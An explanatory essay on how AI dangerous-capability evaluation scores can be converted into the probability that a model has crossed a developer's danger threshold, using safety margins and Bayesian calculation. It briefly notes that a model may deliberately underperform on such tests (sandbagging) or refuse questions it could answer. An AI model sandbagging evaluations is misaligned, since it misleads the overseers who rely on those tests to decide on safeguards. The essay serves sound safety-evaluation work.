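# From AI capability scores to the probability of crossing a danger threshold

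## What a test score says and what a danger threshold asks

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Government institutes, independent evaluators and the companies that build the most advanced systems run these tests to learn whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into a protected computer network, or do the work of AI researchers. The results inform decisions about safeguards and release, and sometimes about whether to continue development.

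A test result is usually an average, such as "50% of tasks solved". The decision, however, depends on the probability that the system's real ability has reached a level that its developer or a regulator has named as dangerous. Estimating that probability from the average takes several steps, most of them uncertain.

### How an average score comes about

An evaluation starts from a task with an outcome that someone can check. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide for people who design safety tests, gives an example from cybersecurity. The evaluator gives the model software with a security flaw, and the model passes if it exploits the flaw and submits the information hidden behind it. Even for a task this simple, the result is hard to interpret. If the same flaw appeared in the training data, the model may only be reciting a solution. A model with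 internet access may look the flaw up, but removing that access means the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online.

One task reveals little, so evaluators use many. They also repeat each task, because a language model's output is partly random and it can fail a task it solved a minute earlier. In a test of 100 tasks with five attempts at each, a task the model solves four times scores 80%, and the test score is the average of the 100 percentages.

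That procedure involves a choice, since an evaluator could instead count a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance on each independent attempt would get credit for the task about 67% of the time. For an attacker who can retry freely and tell when an attempt has worked, the chance of success is closer to 67% than to 20%.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also covers evaluations that aren't sets of puzzles. Some test a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Others are simulations in which novices attempt a long stretch of an attack with or without the model's help. The score from such a simulation is the difference in success rates between the novices who had help and those who didn't. That score is still an average, and it leaves the same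 gap between score and decision.

### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' safety policies, finds that most contain such thresholds. Developers compare evaluation results with these thresholds to judge whether a model has crossed one.

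OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers of thresholds. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds beside the precautions Anthropic plans for itself and the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind follows, pairs "Critical Capability Levels" with slightly lower "alert thresholds" that prompt a closer look before a model reaches the dangerous level.

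These rules change often. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of OpenAI's framework was coming. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy commits Anthropic to a delay only in certain cases that depend on what its competitors are doing, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

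The thresholds contain almost nothing that a test can measure directly. For example, a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training, enough for them to create known biological or chemical threats. That definition includes no percentage, so somebody has to choose a cut-off score, meaning a test score that stands for the capability threshold or gives warning of it. OpenAI calls its cut-off scores "indicative thresholds" and fixes them in advance, but it describes the automated tests behind them as proxies and bases the final determination on a judgment of all the evidence. Anthropic specifies less in advance, writing that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

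Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be clear enough that experts who look at the results agree on whether the model exceeds it, and they want any argument about what the threshold means to happen while the test is being designed. "Meaningful assistance" probably does not meet that standard, because two biologists could look at the same transcript and disagree about whether the model provided it.

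### Why an average does not give the probability of crossing

A system's true capability is what it could do if someone fully drew out its abilities. Gekker and colleagues write that evaluators can only estimate it, through indirect tests and expert assessment. The crossing probability is the probability, given the evidence, that true capability is at or above the capability threshold.

Suppose ability is measured on a scale where 60 is the danger threshold, and an evaluator's best estimate for each of two models is 50. Based on these estimates alone, the models look equally safe. But suppose the first estimate has a standard uncertainty of 2 points and the second has a standard uncertainty of 10. (A standard uncertainty is the typical size of the error; if errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard uncertainty of the estimate about two times in three.) The threshold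 is then five standard uncertainties above the estimate for the first model, but only one above the estimate for the second. The table adds a third model with a higher estimate.

| Best estimate | Standard uncertainty | Crossing probability at a threshold of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| 50 | 10 | about 16% |
| 55 | 2 | about 0.6% |

So two models with the same score can differ in their probability of crossing the threshold by a factor of more than half a million. A model with a higher score can also have a lower probability of crossing. The model at 55 is far less likely to be above the threshold than the imprecisely measured model at 50, so a decision-maker who sees only the estimated scores would worry about the wrong model.

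The 16% would change only modestly under a somewhat different curve. The 1 in 3.5 million is much more fragile, because it depends on the bell curve being accurate five standard uncertainties out and on nothing having gone wrong with the test. The Frontier Model Forum lists two such problems: a model may refuse to answer questions it could answer, and it may deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. A very small crossing probability therefore depends mostly on how much one trusts the test. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a problem spoiled the test, and that in that case the evaluator would give the model a 50% chance of being above 60. The crossing probability is then at least 0.5%, more than ten thousand times the figure in the table.

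Whether 16% is too high depends on how much harm each of two possible mistakes would do. A miss, which treats a system as below the threshold when it is above, can put a dangerous system into use without the protection it needs. A false alarm, the opposite mistake, holds back a useful system, and Gekker and colleagues add that it may lead people to stop trusting the evaluation and then ignore it when the danger is real. An average alone doesn't help weigh these mistakes against each other, because it doesn't show how likely either one is.

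### Three different things called a "distribution"

Evaluators who know that an average is not enough often report a distribution as well. But "distribution" can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

A distribution of scores can mean the spread of results across tasks. A model that always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 50 averages 50%, with every task's result at either 0 or 100. A model that solves every task exactly half the time has the same average but no spread. The spread matters because an attack may depend on precisely the tasks that a model never solves. But it describes how ability varies from one problem to another. Half of the first model's results lie above 60, but that does not mean the model has a 50% chance of having crossed a threshold at 60. More testing does not remove the spread, because it is a property of the model and the tasks.

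The word can also mean the uncertainty about the average, which is how far the score might have moved if the evaluator had drawn other tasks of the same kind. Error bars on published charts normally show this. If the model attempts each task once and solves about half of them, the uncertainty is about 5 points with 100 tasks and about half a point with 10,000. An evaluator with enough money can make it as small as they like, but the score is then a precise measure only of how this model performs on this kind of task with these instructions and tools.

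The probability that a model has crossed a danger threshold has to be calculated from the uncertainty about its true capability. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a posterior distribution, which is the range of values still plausible for an unknown quantity after the data are in, with a probability for each. The crossing probability is the share of this distribution at or above the threshold. The distribution includes uncertainty about the average and every other reason the average might be a poor guide to what the model could do. The 2 points and 10 points in the example have to be uncertainties of this kind. If an evaluator uses the error bar from a chart instead, the calculation gives the chance that a much longer version of the same test would produce a score above 60.

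### What stands between the score and the decision

Scientists who study measurement have long separated random error, which averages out over many readings, from systematic error, which does not. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, points to their methods for combining the two into one statement of uncertainty. For capability thresholds, the uncertainty comes from four sources.

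Measurement error is the difference between the score a model gets and the score it would get on the same test set-up with unlimited tasks, unlimited repeats and perfect grading.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's performance on the test and what it could achieve with better prompting, tools, training or computing time. Correcting for this gap can only raise the capability estimate. OpenAI tests with its highest settings, its best supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but it still treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If better tools would add five points to the first model in the table, its estimate rises from 50 to 55 and its probability of crossing the threshold rises from negligible to 0.6%.

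Success at a test's tasks may also not carry over to the harmful act that the threshold describes. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, illustrates this problem. In one study, people without expertise who used an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A test based on written protocols would have put those models much closer to the threshold than a test based on laboratory work. However, a trial of that size could have missed a modest effect, and the models it covers are now more than a year old.

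The last source of uncertainty is the location of the threshold. Someone has to decide which score corresponds to a phrase such as "meaningful assistance", and they may choose the wrong one. If the threshold of 60 in the example is uncertain by 5 points, the probability that the well-measured model at 50 crosses it rises to about 3%.

Longer tests reduce measurement error but not the other three sources of uncertainty. This is awkward because measurement error is also the easiest of the four to calculate, and so the most likely to be published.

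### Four views on how to decide

Developers and researchers disagree about how to use test scores to decide when to act. One approach is to set a cut-off score for action a deliberate distance below the level believed to be dangerous. This safety margin is meant to keep ordinary errors from letting a model cross the threshold unnoticed. A second approach is to calculate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold and act when it exceeds a limit chosen beforehand. A third is for experts to weigh the scores with everything else they know and act when they cannot rule out a crossing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies this standard to the company's Astra model. A fourth is to estimate the probability of harm, which depends on the model's capability, who would misuse it and how well the safeguards hold.

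## The first view: set a cut-off score and keep a margin below it

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to set a cut-off in advance and act when a model reaches it. If evaluators believe that a score of 60 marks the danger level, they might require action at 40, leaving a 20-point margin for error. They then don't have to estimate a probability when the results come in.

### Why fix the number in advance

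The case for setting a cut-off in advance is largely about timing. A developer that has just finished training a model has spent a great deal of money on it, and competitors may be weeks from releasing theirs. If the developer still hasn't decided what a score means, the people interpreting it have strong reasons to find it reassuring. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, include this among the barriers to good testing: when a deadline is close, staff dismiss an early warning as a false positive and put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. If the company had written down a cut-off a year earlier, staff could still dismiss the warning, but they would have to overrule the cut-off openly. Fixing the number early also moves any argument about it to the design stage, where Gekker and colleagues want that argument to happen.

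A fixed cut-off also gives outsiders something to check. An auditor with access to the model and the tasks can rerun the test and see whether the score is above 40, but can't do the same with a judgment by a company's experts that the evidence looked fine. When METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, published an example protocol in 2024, it wanted a procedure that developers could specify ahead of time and outsiders could audit, with as little as possible left to the judgment of a small group.

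### How METR's protocol works

The protocol is for AI systems that could carry out a harmful project by themselves from start to finish. METR aimed for a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month for a few million dollars.

The evaluator starts with tasks that span a wide range of difficulty. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level taking about four times as long as the one below. The easiest are coding questions that take a few minutes. One of the hardest is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a set of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. The developer may tune the model's prompts and tools on one set of tasks, but the score has to come from a separate set.

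To get a single number, the evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages. The formula 4^L / 60 converts this sum, L, into a time horizon in hours. The table has two of METR's invented examples.

| Time the task takes a person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | 50% | 50% |
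| 4–16 hours | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | 0% | 30% |
| 64–256 hours | 0% | 20% |
| METR's time horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Model A's success rates add up to about 3.3, which gives 1.7 hours. Model B's result is only slightly higher, although it completes a fifth of the tasks that take a person weeks, and those tasks look most like a real attack.

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a post from Irregular, the company behind Gekker and colleagues' guide, describes a different way to summarise results. The evaluator picks a success rate beforehand, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the model's performance falls to that rate. Model A reaches the 4-to-16-hour tasks, while Model B never drops to 10%, so its level is above the top of the scale. A cut-off of 20 hours would clear both models under METR's method but stop Model B under Irregular's. So a developer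 that commits to a cut-off without committing to a way of summarising the results keeps a lot of freedom over which models it clears.

The next step in METR's protocol accounts for chance variation in the score. If the developer's safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below the cut-off, and the 95% confidence interval around the score includes the cut-off, the developer has two options. It can rerun all the tasks until the whole interval lies below the cut-off, with a statistical correction for using the results to decide when to stop, or it can treat the model as above the cut-off, which counts against release. Someone also reads the transcripts of failed attempts to check that the model failed because the task was too hard, not because the software broke.

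The evaluator then raises the score to allow for anything that could make the model more capable after the test, such as further training or better tools, and compares the adjusted score with the cut-off. METR did not feel able to defend a general table of cut-offs and precautions, but it did offer one "very conservative" bound. If a model's time horizon was under an hour, releasing it, or even scaling it up by another factor of four, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The 0.1% came from an example in which a developer keeps its total lifetime risk below 1%, and so can accept only a fraction of that from each of the next few models. Today's leading models have time horizons well past one hour, so the bound no longer applies to them.

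### The probability inside a margin

METR used judgment to tie its bound to a probability of catastrophe. But any margin implies a probability of crossing the danger level, whether or not anyone calculates it. Suppose a model scores exactly at the cut-off, the danger level is m points higher, and nothing else was known about the model beforehand. If the evaluator's total error follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the probability that the model's true capability has reached the danger level is about Φ(−m/s). Here Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

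| Standard deviation of total error | Crossing probability with a 20-point margin | Margin that leaves a 1% crossing probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | about 0.2% | 16 points |
| 10 points | about 2% | 23 points |
| 14.5 points | about 8% | 34 points |

Depending on s, a 20-point margin can therefore mean a chance of about 1 in 500 or about 1 in 12 that a model scoring right at the cut-off has crossed the danger threshold. The chance is smaller for a model that scores well below the cut-off. A developer that publishes its margin but not s tells readers very little about the risk it is accepting.

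The formula assumes that errors are as likely to overstate a model's capability as to understate it, which is optimistic for capability tests. If the test understates the model's capability by 10 points on average, half of the margin is gone. With an s of 7, the crossing probability then rises from 0.2% to about 8%.

### Guard bands and coin tosses

Manufacturers use the same kind of margin, which they call a guard band, just inside a specification limit. An inspector rejects any part that measures within it, because the measurement could be slightly off and the part could actually be over the limit. The international standard ISO 14253-1 adjusts the acceptance and rejection zones in this way.

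Jiang and Yang (2026) analyzed approval without a margin in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. The index they studied measures how comfortably a production process stays within its tolerances. Buyers commonly approve a process if its index, estimated from a few dozen measurements, is at least 1.33. Jiang and Yang proved that when the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. With more measurements, the estimates get closer to 1.33, but about half of the estimates still fall below it.

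Larger samples help when a process is near the limit but not exactly at it. The range of true values for which the decision is close to a coin toss shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many measurements make it half as wide. In practice, most decisions involve values well outside this range. When Jiang and Yang resampled data on 880 dimensions of manufactured products, with 32 measurements of each, the typical decision never flipped, but for about 8% of the dimensions it flipped more than one time in five.

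They propose calculating the margin from the error in the index. With 32 measurements, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.18. A buyer who wants to approve a process exactly at the limit only 5% of the time should add 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.29, to the limit and require an index of 1.62.

For dangerous capabilities, a high score is the bad outcome, so the guard band goes below the limit. If a developer put its cut-off at the danger level of 60, a model whose measured ability would settle at exactly 60 would pass half the time, however many tasks the developer added. With a cut-off of 40, it is models whose true level is around 40 that would pass about half the time, and misjudging them matters much less.

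Jiang and Yang's margin covers only sampling error, so it shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. But a margin for an AI system can't shrink that far, because it must also cover other sources of error, which running more tasks doesn't reduce.

### Growth between tests

Unlike a machined part, a model can become more capable after it is tested. The developer may keep training it, and users build better tools around it. The margin has to cover the growth that could happen before the next test.

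With the 20-point margin and an s of 7, a model scoring just under the cut-off of 40 has a 0.2% crossing probability. If models gain 3 points a month and the next test is three months away, the model could reach 49 before it is tested again. That would leave 11 points of margin and raise the crossing probability to about 6%. At 6 points a month, the probability would reach about 39%. Real jumps can be this large. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, a gain of 42 percentage points in one generation.

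Early safety policies allowed for growth in capability between tests by tying the buffer to the testing schedule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms into one measure, and a sixfold increase meant a model roughly two to two and a half times as large. The company planned tests that it was "confident" a model would pass before it came within one such interval of the danger level. A model that failed could then progress for a full interval and still be below the danger level at the next test. Because the buffer was exactly as large as the gap between tests, the company had to account for every other source of error when judging whether it was "confident" in a test.

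Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, had a similar schedule, with tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Its 2024 revision lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

Google DeepMind has since dropped the fixed intervals. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It assesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for thinking the model acceptable. An alert threshold now has to give warning that a model may reach the danger level before the next assessment, whenever that is. This ties testing to changes in capability, which is sensible because capability is the source of the risk. But the developer decides which changes are material, and outsiders can no longer use a published interval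 to work out how much capability growth the buffer has to cover.

### What happens when the tests are patchy

So far we have assumed that the error is the same size everywhere on the scale. But in practice, evaluators may have many tests for modest abilities and few for dangerous ones. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation.

In this model, all dangers lie on a single line from mild to severe. Each stretch of the line has a "test sensitivity", the rate at which testing detects an ability of that severity if the system has it. The evaluator estimates a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Because the model has no false positives, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

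If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability that testing detects nothing in the top d units of a system's real ability is exp(−kd). If k is 0.5 and a system is 5 units past a threshold, there is about an 8% chance that testing has failed to detect the crossing.

Testing can fail in two ways in this model. One is bias, where the estimate falls below the true value. The gap averages about 1/k when the sensitivity is constant, and is larger where tests are sparse. The other is delay, where the system crosses the threshold and the evaluator finds out later or not at all. In one of the paper's illustrations, danger increases by one unit per time step. The average delay is half a step with sensitive tests and one and a half steps with tests a quarter as sensitive. When Bova and colleagues made tests very sparse just beyond the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose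 from just under 10% to 40% for the less sensitive tests. When they moved the threshold into the sparse region, that chance rose above 80%, even where the other tests were good.

Lowering the alarm threshold helps because detection can begin earlier. If the alarm level is m units below the danger level, a system has a probability of exp(−km) of reaching the danger level unnoticed. To hold that probability at 5%, the margin has to be 1.5 units if k is 2 and 6 units if k is 0.5. This curve differs from the bell curve, but here too the size of a margin means little unless we know how good the tests are. Even a wide margin gives little warning if the evaluator has almost no tests for the abilities that fall inside it. Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators with a limited budget split it between tests near the models' current level and tests for more severe dangers.

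All of these numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it hard to infer a sensitivity from any of the real evaluations they looked at, and they don't expect the model's strong assumptions to hold in practice. I would trust the model for the direction of each effect but not for its size.

### Are margins arbitrary?

The obvious objection to a 20-point margin is that the number is arbitrary. Defenders have two answers. One is to calculate the margin as a guard band, using the crossing probability the developer will tolerate and an estimate of the total error. This answers the objection, but a developer that has such an estimate could calculate the crossing probability directly and publish it.

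METR argues that an early-warning margin doesn't need to be precise. When a model crosses the early-warning line, the developer should often pause and build better tests, which is less burdensome than taking heavy precautions against a danger that may not exist. It makes sense to err towards a wide margin, because one that is too wide causes some delay, while one that is too narrow could let a dangerous system through. I find this fairly persuasive as long as pausing is a small burden, though a developer in a close race may not see it as one.

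Google DeepMind's handling of Gemini 3 Pro is a good example of an alarm that does little harm if it goes off early. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company had already begun work on a harder set of 13 challenges that simulate complete, multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. The company's experts concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but the company kept its precautions in place.

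The alarm worked as intended here, but the final decision rested on expert judgment and a small test. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a model able to solve a fifth of all such attacks would still score zero about 5% of the time. But Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a single success as a solution, which makes a zero more reassuring than it would be after one attempt.

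### Do cut-offs go stale?

A cut-off is useful only while some models score below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Once every new model reaches that threshold, evaluators can't use it to tell which ones need the most attention. They then need harder tasks, which may require a new cut-off.

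METR gives each level of difficulty a fixed weight in the total score so that evaluators can add tasks to a level without changing the score they should expect from a given model. The cut-off can then stay the same as the test improves. This works only if the levels are sound, and METR concedes that the time a task takes a person is not a great measure of how hard it is for a model.

Changing the cut-off itself needs more care. Google DeepMind's current framework lets the company tighten its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. It also lets the company update a threshold that a model has just reached, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Both rules are reasonable if the company wants an accurate alarm, but the second lets it reinterpret a result after seeing it, which fixed cut-offs were meant to prevent.

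Something close to this happened with the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached it, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, though it concluded after further analysis that the model hadn't. In September 2025 the company revised its framework to focus on expected real-world harm instead of capability alone. Two months later it reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a gene-cloning benchmark and about as well on a virology laboratory benchmark.

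The new threshold may well be better. Google DeepMind describes it as more appropriately calibrated to real harm, and the company kept its precautions for Gemini 3 Pro anyway. But METR had warned in its protocol that developers would face intense pressure to build new tests that give the result they want, and that replacing tests after a crossing could undermine the accountability that made cut-offs attractive. It proposed that independent experts, and where possible the public, scrutinise both the new tests and the results. A developer could also report how a new model scores against both the old and new thresholds. Readers could then tell whether the model no longer reached the threshold because it was less dangerous than its predecessor or because the company had changed the threshold.

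## The second view: calculate the probability that the threshold is crossed

Under the second view, a developer calculates the crossing probability itself, publishes it and acts when it passes a limit chosen beforehand.

### Why state the number at all

An outsider can challenge the claim "The crossing probability is about 25%, assuming that better tools would add 10 points to the score" more easily than "Our safety margin is 20 points", because anyone who thinks 10 points is too few can substitute another figure and recalculate. Lingenfelter (2026), in *When Bayesian Numbers Look Firmer Than They Are*, defends Bayesian reasoning on these grounds. This method starts from what seemed plausible beforehand and revises it according to how well each possibility explains the evidence. Lingenfelter thinks it still requires judgment, but that the judgment moves into the setup of the calculation,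 where people have to expose their assumptions.

Calculating a probability also lets an evaluator combine different kinds of error. Chance variation can be estimated from the test itself, the elicitation gap from experience with earlier models, and doubt about the cut-off from how much experts disagree about what "meaningful assistance" means. The evaluator can write each as a range of values with a probability for each value, then combine the ranges. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that no single benchmark can show whether a model has crossed an intolerable level of risk, and recommends a larger version of this method for cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which the probability of each depends on the ones leading into it.

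Finally, a decision-maker can weigh a probability against the consequences of being wrong, as measurement scientists already do. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), shows inspectors how to calculate a "conformance probability", the probability that an item meets a specified requirement. They can then set their acceptance limits to minimise the cost of accepting items that don't meet the requirement and rejecting items that do. The US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) recommends Bayesian methods to defence officials who must judge whether a system under test would give soldiers the capability they need.

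The OIML guide assumes that inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise, such as a steel block expanding in a warm room. Nobody can correct for an elicitation gap as confidently, so the calculation has to include the gap as another unknown.

### The calculation

There are three unknown quantities, all in points on the test's scale:

- p is the model's true success rate on tasks like these, with this test set-up.
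- g is the elicitation gap.
- t is the score that really corresponds to the capability threshold. The chosen cut-off is a best guess at t.

The model's true capability is p + g, and it has crossed the threshold if p + g is at least t. The crossing probability is therefore

Pr(p + g ≥ t, given the test results).

One way to average over the posterior distribution is to have a computer draw plausible values of p, g and t, check whether p + g reaches t, and repeat this many thousands of times. The crossing probability is the share of draws in which p + g reaches t.

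There is a shortcut if the three quantities are independent and each roughly follows a bell curve. Their uncertainties then combine as the square root of the sum of squares, and

crossing probability ≈ Φ( (mean of p + mean of g − mean of t) / √(s_p² + s_g² + s_t²) ),

where each s is a standard deviation. This is the margin formula from the first view, with the same Φ and with the total error split into its parts.

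### A model that solves 20 of 50 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks once each and solves 20, and the cut-off is 60%. To calculate the probability that p is above the cut-off, the evaluator needs a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value of p was before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

After 20 successes and 30 failures, the plausibility of each success rate p is proportional to p²⁰(1 − p)³⁰. This is a beta distribution with a mean of 40.4% and a standard deviation of 6.7 points. About 0.2% of it lies above 60%, which would be the crossing probability if sampling were the only source of error.

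Suppose the evaluator believes that better elicitation would add about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8. The best estimate rises to 50.4 and the combined standard deviation to 10.5, which gives a crossing probability of about 18%. If better elicitation were known to add exactly 10 points, the probability would be only about 8%. The rest comes from uncertainty about how much it would add.

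The cut-off is uncertain too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk but acknowledges that it still has important quantitative uncertainties. In clinical trials, the smallest improvement that would matter to a patient is similarly uncertain. Harrell, in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*, blames some of the problems with trials on researchers who pretend to know that number exactly. If the evaluator gives the cut-off a standard deviation of 10 points, the crossing probability rises to about 25%.

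| Sources of error included | Best estimate of capability | Combined standard deviation | Crossing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 40.4 | 6.7 | about 0.2% |
| Sampling and elicitation gap | 50.4 | 10.5 | about 18% |
| Sampling, elicitation gap and cut-off | 50.4 | 14.5 | about 25% |

The same 20 solved tasks therefore give a probability of 1 in 500 or 1 in 4, depending on how much of the uncertainty the evaluator includes. The extra uncertainty raises the probability because the best estimate is below the cut-off. If the best estimate were 70, the same uncertainty would lower the probability towards 50%.

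Running more tasks would help little. With thousands of tasks and a success rate of exactly 40%, the crossing probability would fall only from 25% to about 22%. The figures for the gap and the cut-off are assumed in this example rather than taken from the test.

The calculation also works for thresholds that aren't based on an average, such as the number of tasks a model solves reliably. Each task then needs its own posterior distribution. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies this approach to a comparison of two chatbots on 80 prompts. In a single run, the judge preferred model A on 41 prompts, which looks like a tie. With repeated runs, the judge preferred A more than three-quarters of the time on 23 prompts and preferred B that consistently on about 20 others. One attempt per task can't reveal this, because a model will usually pass both a task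 it solves 60% of the time and one it solves 99% of the time.

### When the errors aren't independent

The shortcut treats errors in p, g and t as unrelated, but they could easily be related. If the evaluators underestimate attackers in general, attackers will get more out of the model than expected and will also need less help from it. The gap is then larger than the evaluators think and the true cut-off is lower, and both errors make crossing more likely. With a correlation of −0.5 between the gap and the cut-off, the crossing probability rises from 25% to about 29%.

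Conversely, better tools may help more on the test's tasks than in real attacks. The gap on the test is then large, but a model also needs a higher test score to be dangerous. If the correlation between the gap and that required score is +0.5, the probability of crossing the threshold falls to about 20%.

Treating related tasks as independent can distort the probability more. Suppose the 50 tasks are really ten tasks, each in five nearly identical versions, and a model that solves one version solves all five. The evaluator has learned only that the model solves 4 of 10. The crossing probability from sampling error alone is about 10% instead of 0.2%, and with all three sources it is about 33%.

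The bell curve is also an approximation. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, it gives the elicitation gap about a one-in-ten chance of being negative, which is impossible by definition. Removing the negative values and rescaling the rest raises the 18% to about 20% and the 25% to about 28%. A lopsided distribution might also be more realistic, since most attackers may add little while a few add a lot. For example, an 80% chance of 6 points and a 20% chance of 26 has the same mean and standard deviation, and gives about 18% without the uncertain cut-off and 24% with it. The shape therefore hardly matters here, though it would for a threshold five standard deviations away.

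### How much depends on the prior

Before a test, evaluators know how the previous model did and may have a forecast for the new one, so few of them think every success rate is equally plausible. An informative prior uses this knowledge, and it can considerably change the calculated probability that the threshold is crossed.

*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) reviews this problem for clinical trials and suggests translating a prior into imaginary data, so that people can judge it as critically as they would real data. In the 50-task example, an evaluator who expects little change from a predecessor that solved 30% of such tasks could add 20 imaginary tasks, of which the model solved 6. Another evaluator, who has extrapolated a trend and expects 70%, could add 20 imaginary tasks with 14 solved.

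| Prior | Sampling only | With elicitation gap | With gap and uncertain cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2% | 18% | 25% |
| Uniform plus 6 of 20 imaginary tasks | under 0.01% | 10% | 19% |
| Uniform plus 14 of 20 imaginary tasks | 3% | 44% | 46% |

Twenty imaginary tasks are a lot to add to 50 real ones. Writing the prior this way makes it easy to challenge, because readers can ask where the 14 successes came from. Oke wants the answer to come from empirical research, not one expert's opinion, and wants every analysis to include a reference version without the informative prior. In this example, the uniform row is that reference version.

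The evaluator can also report the strength of the evidence and leave the prior to the reader. Solving 20 of 50 tasks is about 58 times as likely if the true success rate is 40% as if it is 60%. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would now put the probability of the 60% rate at about 2%, and a reader who had been 90% sure of that rate would put it at about 14%. Both readers can accept the factor of 58 even though their probabilities still differ.

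*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses such factors to plan safety tests in which people try to provoke harmful responses. Suppose a model misbehaves on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If 138 prompts produce no harmful response, the odds in favour of the lower rate double, whatever they were before. A tenfold increase takes 458 such prompts. A developer can calculate this before the test to find out whether the test could settle the question.

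### From a probability to a decision

A crossing probability of 25% still leaves the developer to decide what to do. Suppose the developer has two options, to act (with stronger safeguards or a halt) or to carry on. Carrying on is a mistake if the model has crossed the threshold, and it then costs M, the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake if the model hasn't crossed, and it then costs F, the cost of a false alarm. If the crossing probability is q, the expected cost of carrying on is q × M and the expected cost of acting is (1 − q) × F. Acting is cheaper when

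q > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%. In the example, an evaluator who counts only sampling error gets 0.2% and clears the model. Including the elicitation gap raises the probability to 18%, so the developer should act. Including uncertainty about the cut-off as well raises it to 25%, which doesn't change the decision.

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same rule for factories, where the costly mistake is to approve a production process that isn't good enough. It also shows that the rule is equivalent to a safety margin if the errors follow a bell curve. A cost ratio of 20 corresponds to a margin of about 1.67 standard deviations. With all three sources of error in the example, that is about 24 points, measured from the estimate that already includes the elicitation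 gap. The developer would then have to act on any model that solved 13 or more of the 50 tasks, compared with 25 or more if it counted only sampling error.

So the first two views can lead to the same decision, provided that the developer recalculates the margin whenever the uncertainty changes.

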